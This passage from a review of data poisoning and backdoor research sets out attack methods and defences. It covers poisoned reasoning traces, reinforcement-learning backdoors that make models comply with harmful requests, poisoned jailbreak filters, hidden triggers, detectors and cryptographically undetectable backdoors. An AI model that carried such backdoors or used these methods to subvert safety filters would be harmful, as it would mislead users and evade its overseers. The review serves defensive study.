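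The success of individual attacks varied too much to support a general ranking. One attack that uses a different faint trigger for each image succeeded against the vision transformer 1.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and almost 100% of the time on traffic signs, so the resistance on CIFAR-10 can't be a fixed property of vision transformers.

MambaOut's advantage also disappeared when the attack changed. With a patch in the corner of the image as the trigger, the success rate on ImageNet was 35.3% for MambaOut and 99.2% for Vim. Lee and colleagues then used a faint pattern repeated across the whole image, and the rates were 98.3% for MambaOut and 97.9% for Vim. A defence that deletes random patches cut the corner patch's success rate against Vim from 99.2% to 38.8%, but the repeated pattern still worked 94.1% of the time.

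Lee and colleagues also compared two sizes of Vim. The larger one, with 26 million parameters, was harder to poison than the one with 7 million, which is the opposite of what Carlini and Terzis found. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Researchers soon designed attacks specifically for state-space models. *BadViM* (2025) presents an attack on Vision Mamba, the family that includes Vim, and reports that the attack withstands leading defences. *BadScan* (2024) describes another attack that survives retraining, but it isn't data poisoning because it hides the backdoor in the network's architecture.

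None of these comparisons includes a mixture of experts, a design that many large language models use. In such a model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. A backdoor might last longer there, because clean text would rarely change an expert that handles the trigger. But it might be harder to plant if the router spread the poisoned examples over several experts. To find out, researchers would have to train a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary model of similar ability on the same poisoned text. Lee and colleagues also tested only image classifiers and left language models for later work.

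### Poisoning only the reasoning

Reasoning models, the biggest recent change in language models, write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. One way to train them is to fine-tune a model on problems with worked traces, and many people download shared collections of these. An attacker can therefore tamper with the trace and leave the question and answer alone. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes other new attacks, including some that make a model skip its reasoning or reason longer than needed when a trigger appears. However, many attacks in the survey work through prompts and don't involve training data.

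Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tested how far false reasoning alone could change a model's answers. They fine-tuned Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 clean reasoning examples and up to 210 poisoned ones. The reasoning in each poisoned example began with one mathematical problem, wrongly stated that it was equivalent to a second, and then solved the second. The example still ended with the correct answer to the first problem.

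The poison linked the first of four problems to the second, the second to the third and the third to the fourth. The researchers wanted to see whether the model would combine these links and drift from the first problem to the last. A question about one of the problems set off the behaviour, so the attack needed no separate trigger. They tested 100 new versions of each problem. A trace counted as diverted if it ended on a different problem from the one in the question, and an answer if it addressed a different problem.

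With 210 poisoned examples, or 17.4% of the training data, the poison diverted 63.75% of traces but only 14% of final answers. The 63.75% understates how well the model learned the links, because the fourth problem had no onward link. Excluding that problem, 85% of traces were diverted. However, the model rarely followed two links in a row, and 68% of its final answers were correct, close to the 73% it scored with too little poison to divert any traces. On two sets of programming problems, the poison diverted 41% and 36% of traces but only 9% and 8% of answers.

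### Why the answers stayed correct

Foerster and colleagues propose two causes. The first is self-correction, in which a model that writes out its reasoning detects that two problems are not equivalent and returns to the right one. But they saw the model openly discuss the discrepancy in only 17 of 680 outputs, and in one of those it still chose the wrong problem. Open self-correction therefore can't explain most of the gap between 63.75% and 14%, though the model may also have returned to the original problem without comment.

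The second cause is a separation between the reasoning and the answer. Special markers show where each begins, and the model often seemed to start afresh at the answer marker. A reasoning trace might end with a long calculation about the wrong problem, and the answer would then solve the right one correctly. When an output contained extra markers by mistake, the model tended to change course at each one.

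To test this, the researchers put their own marker before the diverted part of each trace. When they also put it at the start of the answers, the share of diverted answers rose from 14% to 19.25%. This suggests the model had learned to associate the marker with the false reasoning, though most answers were still unaffected.

The poison itself may have caused much of the separation, as Foerster and colleagues acknowledge. Every poisoned example showed the model false reasoning followed by a correct answer, so training rewarded it for ignoring the reasoning. In a further test, they also falsified the answers for the last link, and 84% of the model's answers to that problem were then diverted. The rate stayed at about 14% for the other problems, whose poisoned examples still had correct answers. The model therefore resisted poison whose final answers contradicted the attacker's goal, but it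 was not resistant to poisoned reasoning examples in general.

### Thought-Transfer

Four of the same researchers helped design a more effective attack, described in *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, January 2026). It again altered only the reasoning and left the questions and final answers unchanged, but this time it targeted questions that did not appear in the training data.

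In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 reasoning traces, 10 of which they had altered. The altered traces were for chemistry problems, and the researchers used a language model to work the attacker's message into the reasoning. They then asked the fine-tuned model 100 new questions on the target subject and measured the share of answers that contained the message.

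| What the attacker wanted | Subject of the test questions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend an invented chemistry textbook | Chemistry study materials | 79% |
| Recommend a particular privacy product | Online privacy | 69% |
| Give a false account of a chemical concept | Chemistry | 43% |
| Exaggerate how much anonymity a privacy tool gives | Online privacy | 22% |

In a separate experiment on code, the researchers altered 200 of 20,000 traces, and the model used the attacker's chosen software library in 98% of its answers to one kind of programming request. The library was unverified, so an attacker who published malicious code under its name could reach anyone who ran the model's programs.

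Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as a transfer from one task to another, but the poison did mention the target subject. For example, a trace about a chemical reaction might also discuss how to protect research data online. The poison therefore supplied the link between privacy and the product, but the attack still required the model to carry a recommendation from its reasoning about one kind of question into its answers to another.

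The results show that false reasoning can affect final answers even when every answer in the training data is correct. Foerster and colleagues' earlier study probably got a different result because its poisoned examples contained correct answers to the same problems it was attacking. In *Thought-Transfer*, the correct answers were to chemistry problems, so no fine-tuning example showed the model answering a privacy question without recommending the product. The lower success rates for false concepts fit this explanation, because the model had presumably learned the correct concepts in pretraining. The studies also used different model sizes and fine-tuning methods, so a direct test would have to change only the answers.

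Letting the model reason for longer did not consistently protect it. The attack's success rate for recommendations stayed near 80% whatever the limit on reasoning tokens. For false concepts, it fell by 12% as the limit rose from 512 to 2,048 tokens, then rose again at 4,096 and above. The attack worked better on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters than on smaller ones.

Further fine-tuning on clean reasoning examples lowered the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. Preference training on mathematical reasoning lowered it from 60% to 51% in a model with 3 billion parameters, but the model's score on a mathematics test also fell, from 63.8% to 51.2%. Neither kind of training included the target questions, so neither directly contradicted the poison.

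The poisoned dataset also made the model better at ordinary tasks, which could tempt people to use it. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. But the baseline model had no reasoning training, so the gain probably comes from the 990 clean examples and would be about as large without the poison.

Reasoning traces are also hard to check because even clean ones contain mistakes, detours and abandoned ideas. When Foerster and colleagues asked another reasoning model to flag logical inconsistencies, it flagged 43.9% of the clean examples. Chaudhari and colleagues had a model score each trace for consistency. At a setting that discarded 14% of the clean traces, this method caught 18% of the poisoned ones.

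### Poisoning reinforcement learning

Developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Because the model writes its own responses, an attacker seems to have less data to poison. Lai and colleagues had shown that such training can strengthen a backdoor already in the model. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during reinforcement learning by poisoning only the tasks.

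Each poisoned task combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, and was worded so that a model that refused the request would also fail to solve the problem. The checker worked as intended and graded only the answer to the problem, but a model could earn the reward only by complying with the request.

The training method compares several attempts at the same task. It scores each attempt by

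(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and makes attempts with positive scores more likely. Say a model makes eight attempts at a poisoned task, complying and earning a reward of 1 in two of them and refusing in the other six. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each compliant attempt scores about +1.7 and each refusal about −0.6. As training repeats this, the model complies more often. If it refused every time, all the rewards would be equal and it would learn nothing from the task. The attack therefore relies on safety training having made harmful answers rare without removing them completely.

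Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 clean ones, a poison rate of about 2%. After training on the mathematics set, a model with 3 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 74.4% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The rate was 67.1% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 64.3% for one with 14 billion. The same models trained without poison did so 11% to 16% of the time. The poison barely changed performance on ordinary tasks. The number of poisoned tasks again mattered much more than the amount of clean data, though these datasets are small.

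The researchers also planted similar backdoors using other training methods, to compare them with the new one. Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples to match the effect of 200 poisoned tasks in the new method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was the hardest to poison, because the attacker had to corrupt both the training tasks and the reward model that scores the answers. Replacing human feedback with an automatic checker made poisoning easier, because the attacker no longer had to corrupt a reward model.

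The backdoor from reinforcement learning was also broader and harder to remove. It succeeded 81.9% of the time on kinds of harmful task that the poison didn't cover, compared with 38.9% for a backdoor made by fine-tuning with 200 examples. Two defences designed for backdoors lowered the fine-tuned backdoor's success rate to 28.5% and 23.5%, but the reinforcement learning backdoor still succeeded 57.0% and 61.0% of the time. Guo and colleagues think fine-tuning teaches a model particular responses, while reinforcement learning changes how it decides what to do.

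The attack has weaknesses. Its trigger is a long set of instructions, which a filter could look for, and it can only make a model comply with harmful requests. It also took careful design. When the researchers left out one step in choosing the poisoned tasks, the success rate on one test fell from 59.0% to 9.3%. The attacker must also get the tasks into the developer's training set, which is most plausible if the developer downloads task collections from strangers.

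Guo and colleagues also tried the attack on a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, where it succeeded 84.2% of the time. The rate was 83.0% for the shortest reasoning traces and 87.0% for the longest. They conclude that longer reasoning strengthens the attack, but a difference of four points in one small model is weak evidence for that. Still, the high success rate on the longest traces counts against the hope that reasoning will protect a model from a backdoor.

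### Models that see and write

Vision-language models, which take an image and produce text, combine two kinds of system that attackers had already learned to poison. *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) shows that defences built for those systems can also work on the combined models. Many earlier backdoors made a vision-language model insert a fixed sentence whenever the image contained a trigger. Tran and Nguyen adapted a text-model defence that removes words that don't fit the rest of a sentence. It cut the success rate of one attack from 98.2% to 1.8% and that of another from 93.2% to 2.9%. A second defence, adapted from image classifiers, detected nearly all the poisoned images in two other attacks.

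They then built a backdoor, Phantasia, to withstand both defences. When the trigger is present, the backdoored model answers a question the attacker chose in advance instead of the user's. The answer fits the image and reads naturally. The first defence removed nothing from these answers, but the second still caught the attack in some settings.

Phantasia's reported success rates, 20.4% for captions and 55.2% for questions on one dataset each, are not comparable with most others because they measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer. By another measure, every caption followed the attacker's instructions. The attack is a form of model poisoning, and nobody has shown that poisoned web pages could produce the same behaviour. Tran and Nguyen did not test a defence revised in response to Phantasia.

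### Accidental resistance

Most of the resistance in these experiments was a side effect of choices made for other reasons. MambaOut's designers left out the running memory because they thought image classification didn't need it, and developers separate reasoning from answers for reasons unrelated to poison. The newer face-recognition models that resisted old poisoned photos were built for accuracy. Unlike a certified defence, this resistance comes with no proof, and researchers have tested it against only some attacks.

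When researchers designed an attack for a resistant system, the resistance usually shrank. Lee and colleagues overcame MambaOut's resistance within the same paper, and *Thought-Transfer* appeared four months after the first study of poisoned reasoning. But failed adaptations may have gone unpublished. Researchers could also try again when an attack didn't work, which is harder for an attacker who poisons data through the web. Even accidental resistance might therefore stop such an attacker for a while.

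Developers could also remove accidental resistance without noticing. Foerster and colleagues found that poisoning diverted a model's reasoning traces more often than its answers. Many researchers want a model's written reasoning to show how it really reached its answer, so that people can monitor it. If they succeed, false reasoning in the training data should affect answers more often, narrowing that gap.

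## What adaptive security can and cannot do against poisoning

Accidental resistance can disappear, so developers also need defences that they choose and test deliberately. Adaptive security means testing a defence against attackers who know how it works, and revising it as attacks and models change. An attacker who poisons web pages has to act first. The developer can then examine the data before training, the model before release and its behaviour in use, with methods that may not have existed when the attacker wrote the pages.

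This order helps only if someone finds the backdoor in time. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after the first incident, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model. And until the attacker uses the trigger, there may be no incident to investigate.

### Why a good test score may not last

If a detector catches 95 of 100 known kinds of backdoor, attackers who choose among them at random will get through 5% of the time. But an attacker who can run the detector will choose one of the five kinds it misses, and the detector then gives no protection. The 95% score is a better guide to how well the detector handles poison that attackers published before it existed, since they couldn't design around it.

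The largest test of backdoor detectors so far is TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had never seen (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*). The detectors often overfitted, working well on the kind of model in one round of tests and poorly on other kinds. Many worked on models with a new network design but not on models trained with a different learning rate or number of passes through the training data.

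In a round on language models, every backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly. The evaluators then ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to random guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, less reliable backdoors lowered the detectors' scores only slightly. But the result matters for web poisoning because an attacker who can't control training may have to settle for an unreliable backdoor. Even Hu and colleagues' strongest backdoor worked on only about half of single attempts, so it would not have qualified for the original test.

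### Keeping records and filtering the data

The earliest defence is to record where each document came from and when the crawler collected it. The developer can also store a hash, a short code computed from the document that changes if the text changes. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, hashes show which pages have changed since the dataset's makers saw them. This protects against attackers who buy expired domains and replace their content. But a hash can't show that the original page was clean, and harmless pages change too, so strict checking also discards good data.

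Source records let a developer treat some text with more suspicion. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight in training, though they did not test this. A developer could also strip user comments from web pages. This would block the route that Graf and colleagues measured, but the model would lose some useful material, such as readers' corrections to a programming tutorial.

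Filtering for poison is harder because the filter has to catch nearly all of it. If an attack needs n documents and the attacker gets m into the raw data, the filter must remove more than

1 − n/m

of them. Take an attack that needs 250 documents. If the attacker places 1,000, the filter has to catch more than 75%. If the attacker places 50,000, it has to catch more than 99.5%. Hu and colleagues point out that their poison leaves a filter little to look for, since it is ordinary prose and one version contains no rare string.

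A developer can usually tolerate many false alarms when filtering training data. Losing 1% of the clean web pages does little harm to a large model, unless those pages contain most of the text on some subject. The developer can therefore set the filter to remove anything mildly suspicious, which would be impractical for a filter that blocks users' requests.

### Checking old data again

A developer who keeps the training data can search it again whenever researchers publish a new attack or a better detector, as in the retroactive defence against altered photos. This may be worthwhile even if the developer can't afford to retrain the model. A single poisoned page may reveal the trigger, which the developer can then test on every model trained on that page. The source records may also help the developer find other pages by the same author.

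The search can still fail if no single example looks suspicious. Draganov and colleagues removed every answer that seemed to favour the target, and their poison still worked, so a better check of individual answers might have found nothing more. People who download a finished model usually can't search its training data, because few developers publish it.

### Training on more clean data

When Souly and colleagues continued training some of their poisoned models on clean text, the backdoors slowly weakened. But studies by Zhan and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues found that clean training can also leave a backdoor mostly intact or make it more visible.

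Training aimed at removing a backdoor can hide it instead. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues searched for inputs that made a backdoored model misbehave, then trained the model to behave well on them. This made the backdoor harder to detect, because the model learned to misbehave only when the real trigger was present.

TrojAI's teams tried several ways to remove backdoors, including fine-tuning, deleting parts of the network and training a new model to imitate the old one. Reese and colleagues report that these methods reduced the threat but could not guarantee a clean model, and that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. A developer who doesn't know the trigger also can't measure whether the removal worked. The clean training involved in building an assistant is therefore useful, but it doesn't remove the need to look for poison.

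### Searching a trained model

TrojAI's teams settled on two main ways to inspect a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when teams had similar clean and backdoored models for comparison, but the signs became too faint to detect in large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computation but was arguably the programme's most successful method, especially as models grew.

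Searching for a trigger is especially hard in language models, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that avoids trying them all by getting the model to generate candidates. The scanner starts the model at the point where a user's message would normally begin and has it write the message, under 510 different settings. Models often reproduce examples from fine-tuning this way, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean examples.

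The scanner then picks out phrases that recur in these texts and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts. A phrase looks suspicious if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes unusually predictable, and the output differs from the normal reply. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten most suspicious phrases greatly changes the model's behaviour. Part of a trigger is often enough for this to work. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

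Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that produced insecure code, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also ran two detectors from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, on some of the fixed-sentence backdoors.

| Model | Number of backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
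|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek distilled Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both older detectors did worse than their designers had reported, even though ICLScan had a description of the exact behaviour to look for. The scanner might also do worse when other people choose the models.

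Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of raising none on 13 models. The false-alarm rate matters most for a site that hosts many models. Suppose a site has a million models, 1,000 of them backdoored, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoors with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would find 880 backdoored models but also flag 9,990 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be real. A company choosing among ten models could investigate every alarm by hand.

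### Backdoors the scanner may miss

The scanner relies on the model reproducing its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption on a backdoor triggered by a topic and a tone rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The paper did not test the whole scanner, but a search that starts from such texts would have little information about the backdoor to use.

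Bullwinkel and colleagues also planted their own backdoors by fine-tuning, where poison can make up a large share of the data. A model might memorize poison less strongly if it came from a few hundred web pages among billions. They did not test the scanner against an attacker who knows how it works and trains a backdoor to avoid the signs it looks for. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one layer among several and notes that it needs the model's files, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's servers.

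Microsoft's later work on detecting edited neurons addresses a different kind of tampering from data poisoning. Training on poisoned data changes many parameters at once, so there may be no small group of unusual ones to find.

A larger test collection could show how far such methods generalise. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models that vary in trigger, goal, size and poison rate, so researchers can test detectors on backdoors they didn't design. The defender in this benchmark has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or trusted clean model for comparison, and doesn't know whether a backdoor exists.

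Some researchers try to detect backdoors from a model's internal activity while it runs. TrojAI's evaluators trained simple classifiers to tell from this activity whether a backdoor was active. The classifiers scored 0.935 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They averaged 0.998 when the attacker had trained the backdoor with one method and 0.865 with another. But the evaluators needed examples containing the trigger to train the classifiers, so this approach helps mainly after someone has found the trigger.

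Recognising a trigger inside a model also does not by itself disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It broke the models' internal activity into separate features and found some that identified the trigger almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features did suppress the switch, which suggests that a developer who knows the trigger may be able to block a backdoor without retraining the model.

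Even clean models learn accidental shortcuts that resemble backdoors. For example, a classifier may associate cows with grass because most photos of cows show both. Reese and colleagues report that such "natural" backdoors were a persistent source of false alarms. Attackers can sometimes exploit these shortcuts, so the alarms may still point to a real weakness.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

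Better detectors can't solve the problem completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer builds a signature check into the model. If one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves like the clean model. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, so testing more inputs doesn't help. Someone who can read the model's parameters might notice the check, however.

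A second construction is undetectable even to a tester who sees all the parameters and the training data. It works for a simple type of model in which the trainer draws the lower layer at random and trains only the layer above it. A malicious trainer draws the random numbers slightly differently, hiding a secret pattern in them. Distinguishing these numbers from ones drawn the normal way would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

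Both proofs assume that the attacker controls the training. An attacker who can only add web pages to the training data can't choose the model's random numbers or build a signature check into it, and ordinary training would be very unlikely to learn such a check from examples. The proofs limit what a company can learn by inspecting a model that someone else trained, but they don't show that poisoned web pages can create undetectable backdoors. They also don't cover defences that don't rely on detection, such as restricting what the model can do.

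### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent backdoor does harm only when the agent acts, so Hu and colleagues consider checks on actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data. They suggest running agents in isolated environments, giving them only the access they need, allowing only approved commands, asking a person to confirm risky ones and using a classifier to screen actions. They did not test any of these defenses against their backdoor.

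Such limits don't require anyone to know the trigger. The backdoors built by Hu and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues both contacted the attacker's server, so blocking connections to unapproved addresses should stop them, however cleverly the attacker wrote the poison. But blocking also makes the agent less useful, because legitimate work also involves downloading software and visiting new websites. People who are frequently asked for confirmation also learn to approve without reading.

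Limits on a model's actions don't prevent harm that looks like normal output, such as a biased product recommendation. Insecure code is an intermediate case, because a company can scan all new code for known kinds of security hole but will miss subtle flaws of other kinds. Scanning also catches holes that a model or a person made by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues used this kind of scan to measure their backdoors.

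### When attackers poison the defence

A defence that learns from new attacks takes in data from attackers. Many companies use a filter to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model do something it would normally refuse. In an approach called rapid response, a company collects a jailbreak that got past its filter, has a language model write variations of it and retrains the filter on them. The filter can then learn to recognise a family of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic uses this approach in the safeguards for some of its models.

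In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of the collected jailbreaks also manipulate the model that writes the variations. They retrained Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety filter from Meta, on 3,000 generated jailbreaks and 3,000 harmless requests. Each collected jailbreak led to about three training examples, so 18 manipulative ones were enough to poison about 1% of the data.

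| What the attacker wanted | Result with 1% poison | Result without poison |
|---|---|---|
| Block harmless multiple-choice questions | 100% blocked | About 0% |
| Block harmless questions about law | 98% blocked | About 0% |
| Let harmful requests through if they mention a chosen fictional subject | 87% let through | 6% |

In the most successful attack of the last kind, the filter missed 96% of harmful requests. Some attacks also hid jailbreaks of the same types the filter had just been retrained to catch. The damage could be narrow enough to escape notice. When attackers targeted one academic subject at a time, the filter blocked an average of 77.8% of questions on that subject but only 4.7% on others.

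Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first used another language model to inspect each collected jailbreak before the system used it. This model missed 10.3% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. At that rate, an attacker who needed 18 to get through would have to submit about 175. The second remedy, cleaning the flagged jailbreaks, worked badly because it often deleted everything or left traces of the attack, so discarding them would be safer.

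For the second remedy, they replaced the model that writes the variations with one trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. The share of blocked law questions fell from 98% to 0%. But they tested this remedy only on that attack, and all their malicious jailbreaks followed fixed, handwritten patterns. They expect an attacker who adapts to the new model to do better. A model that resists such instructions may also write less useful variations.

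A company could also test each retrained filter on requests that outsiders can't influence before deploying it. This would reveal a filter that blocks every multiple-choice question, but no test set can cover every subject an attacker might choose. More checking also delays the response to real jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues argue that current systems are made faster and better at generalising in ways that leave them less resistant to poisoned training data.

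### What official guidance and law require

In NIST's voluntary taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues describe defences such as cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting models, and warn that all of them have limits. They also advise testing new defences against attackers who adapt to them.

The US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the more practical *AI Data Security* in May 2025. It advises organisations to use reliable sources, record where data came from, verify it with hashes and digital signatures, and reassess the risks regularly. It also suggests asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, though such a certificate would not cover poison that nobody has discovered.

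Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed this requirement to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Separate rules already require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adversarially test their models and protect them against cyberattacks.

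Article 15 covers both prevention and response, which is appropriate because poisoning may be discovered only after a model is released. But neither the article nor the guidance sets a minimum detection rate, and the evidence from TrojAI suggests that a fixed rate would be of little use, because a supplier could meet it on familiar backdoors and still miss a new kind. A more useful requirement would be regular testing by outsiders who are allowed to design new backdoors after seeing the defence.

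### Which measures are worth their cost

Source records and stored data are worth having under all three positions on the future of attacks. If attacks keep pace, the records and data help a developer trace the damage after poison is discovered. If attacks fall behind, better detectors can find old poison in the stored data. If attacks stay crude, the records may reveal many pages from the same source. Storage costs little compared with training a large model, but stored data is useful only if someone searches it and can act on what they find.

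Limits on an agent's actions also remain effective under all three, because they don't depend on how the poison looks or how the model learned it. They inconvenience users every day, so the strictest limits make most sense for agents that handle passwords, money or important systems. A chatbot that only writes text needs other protection, such as tests for bias towards particular companies or products.

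The value of filters and model scanners depends on what attackers do. If most poison is crude, they are well worth using, and scanning a downloaded model costs far less than training one. If attackers adapt, clean scans will become less reliable each year unless researchers keep testing the scanners against new backdoors. Certified voting avoids this problem but is still too expensive for large language models.

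Rapid retraining is the hardest to judge because it is most valuable when attacks change quickly, which is also when attackers are most likely to target the retraining itself. A company that uses it should limit how much any one source can contribute to the training data and keep earlier versions of the filter so that it can restore one that worked.
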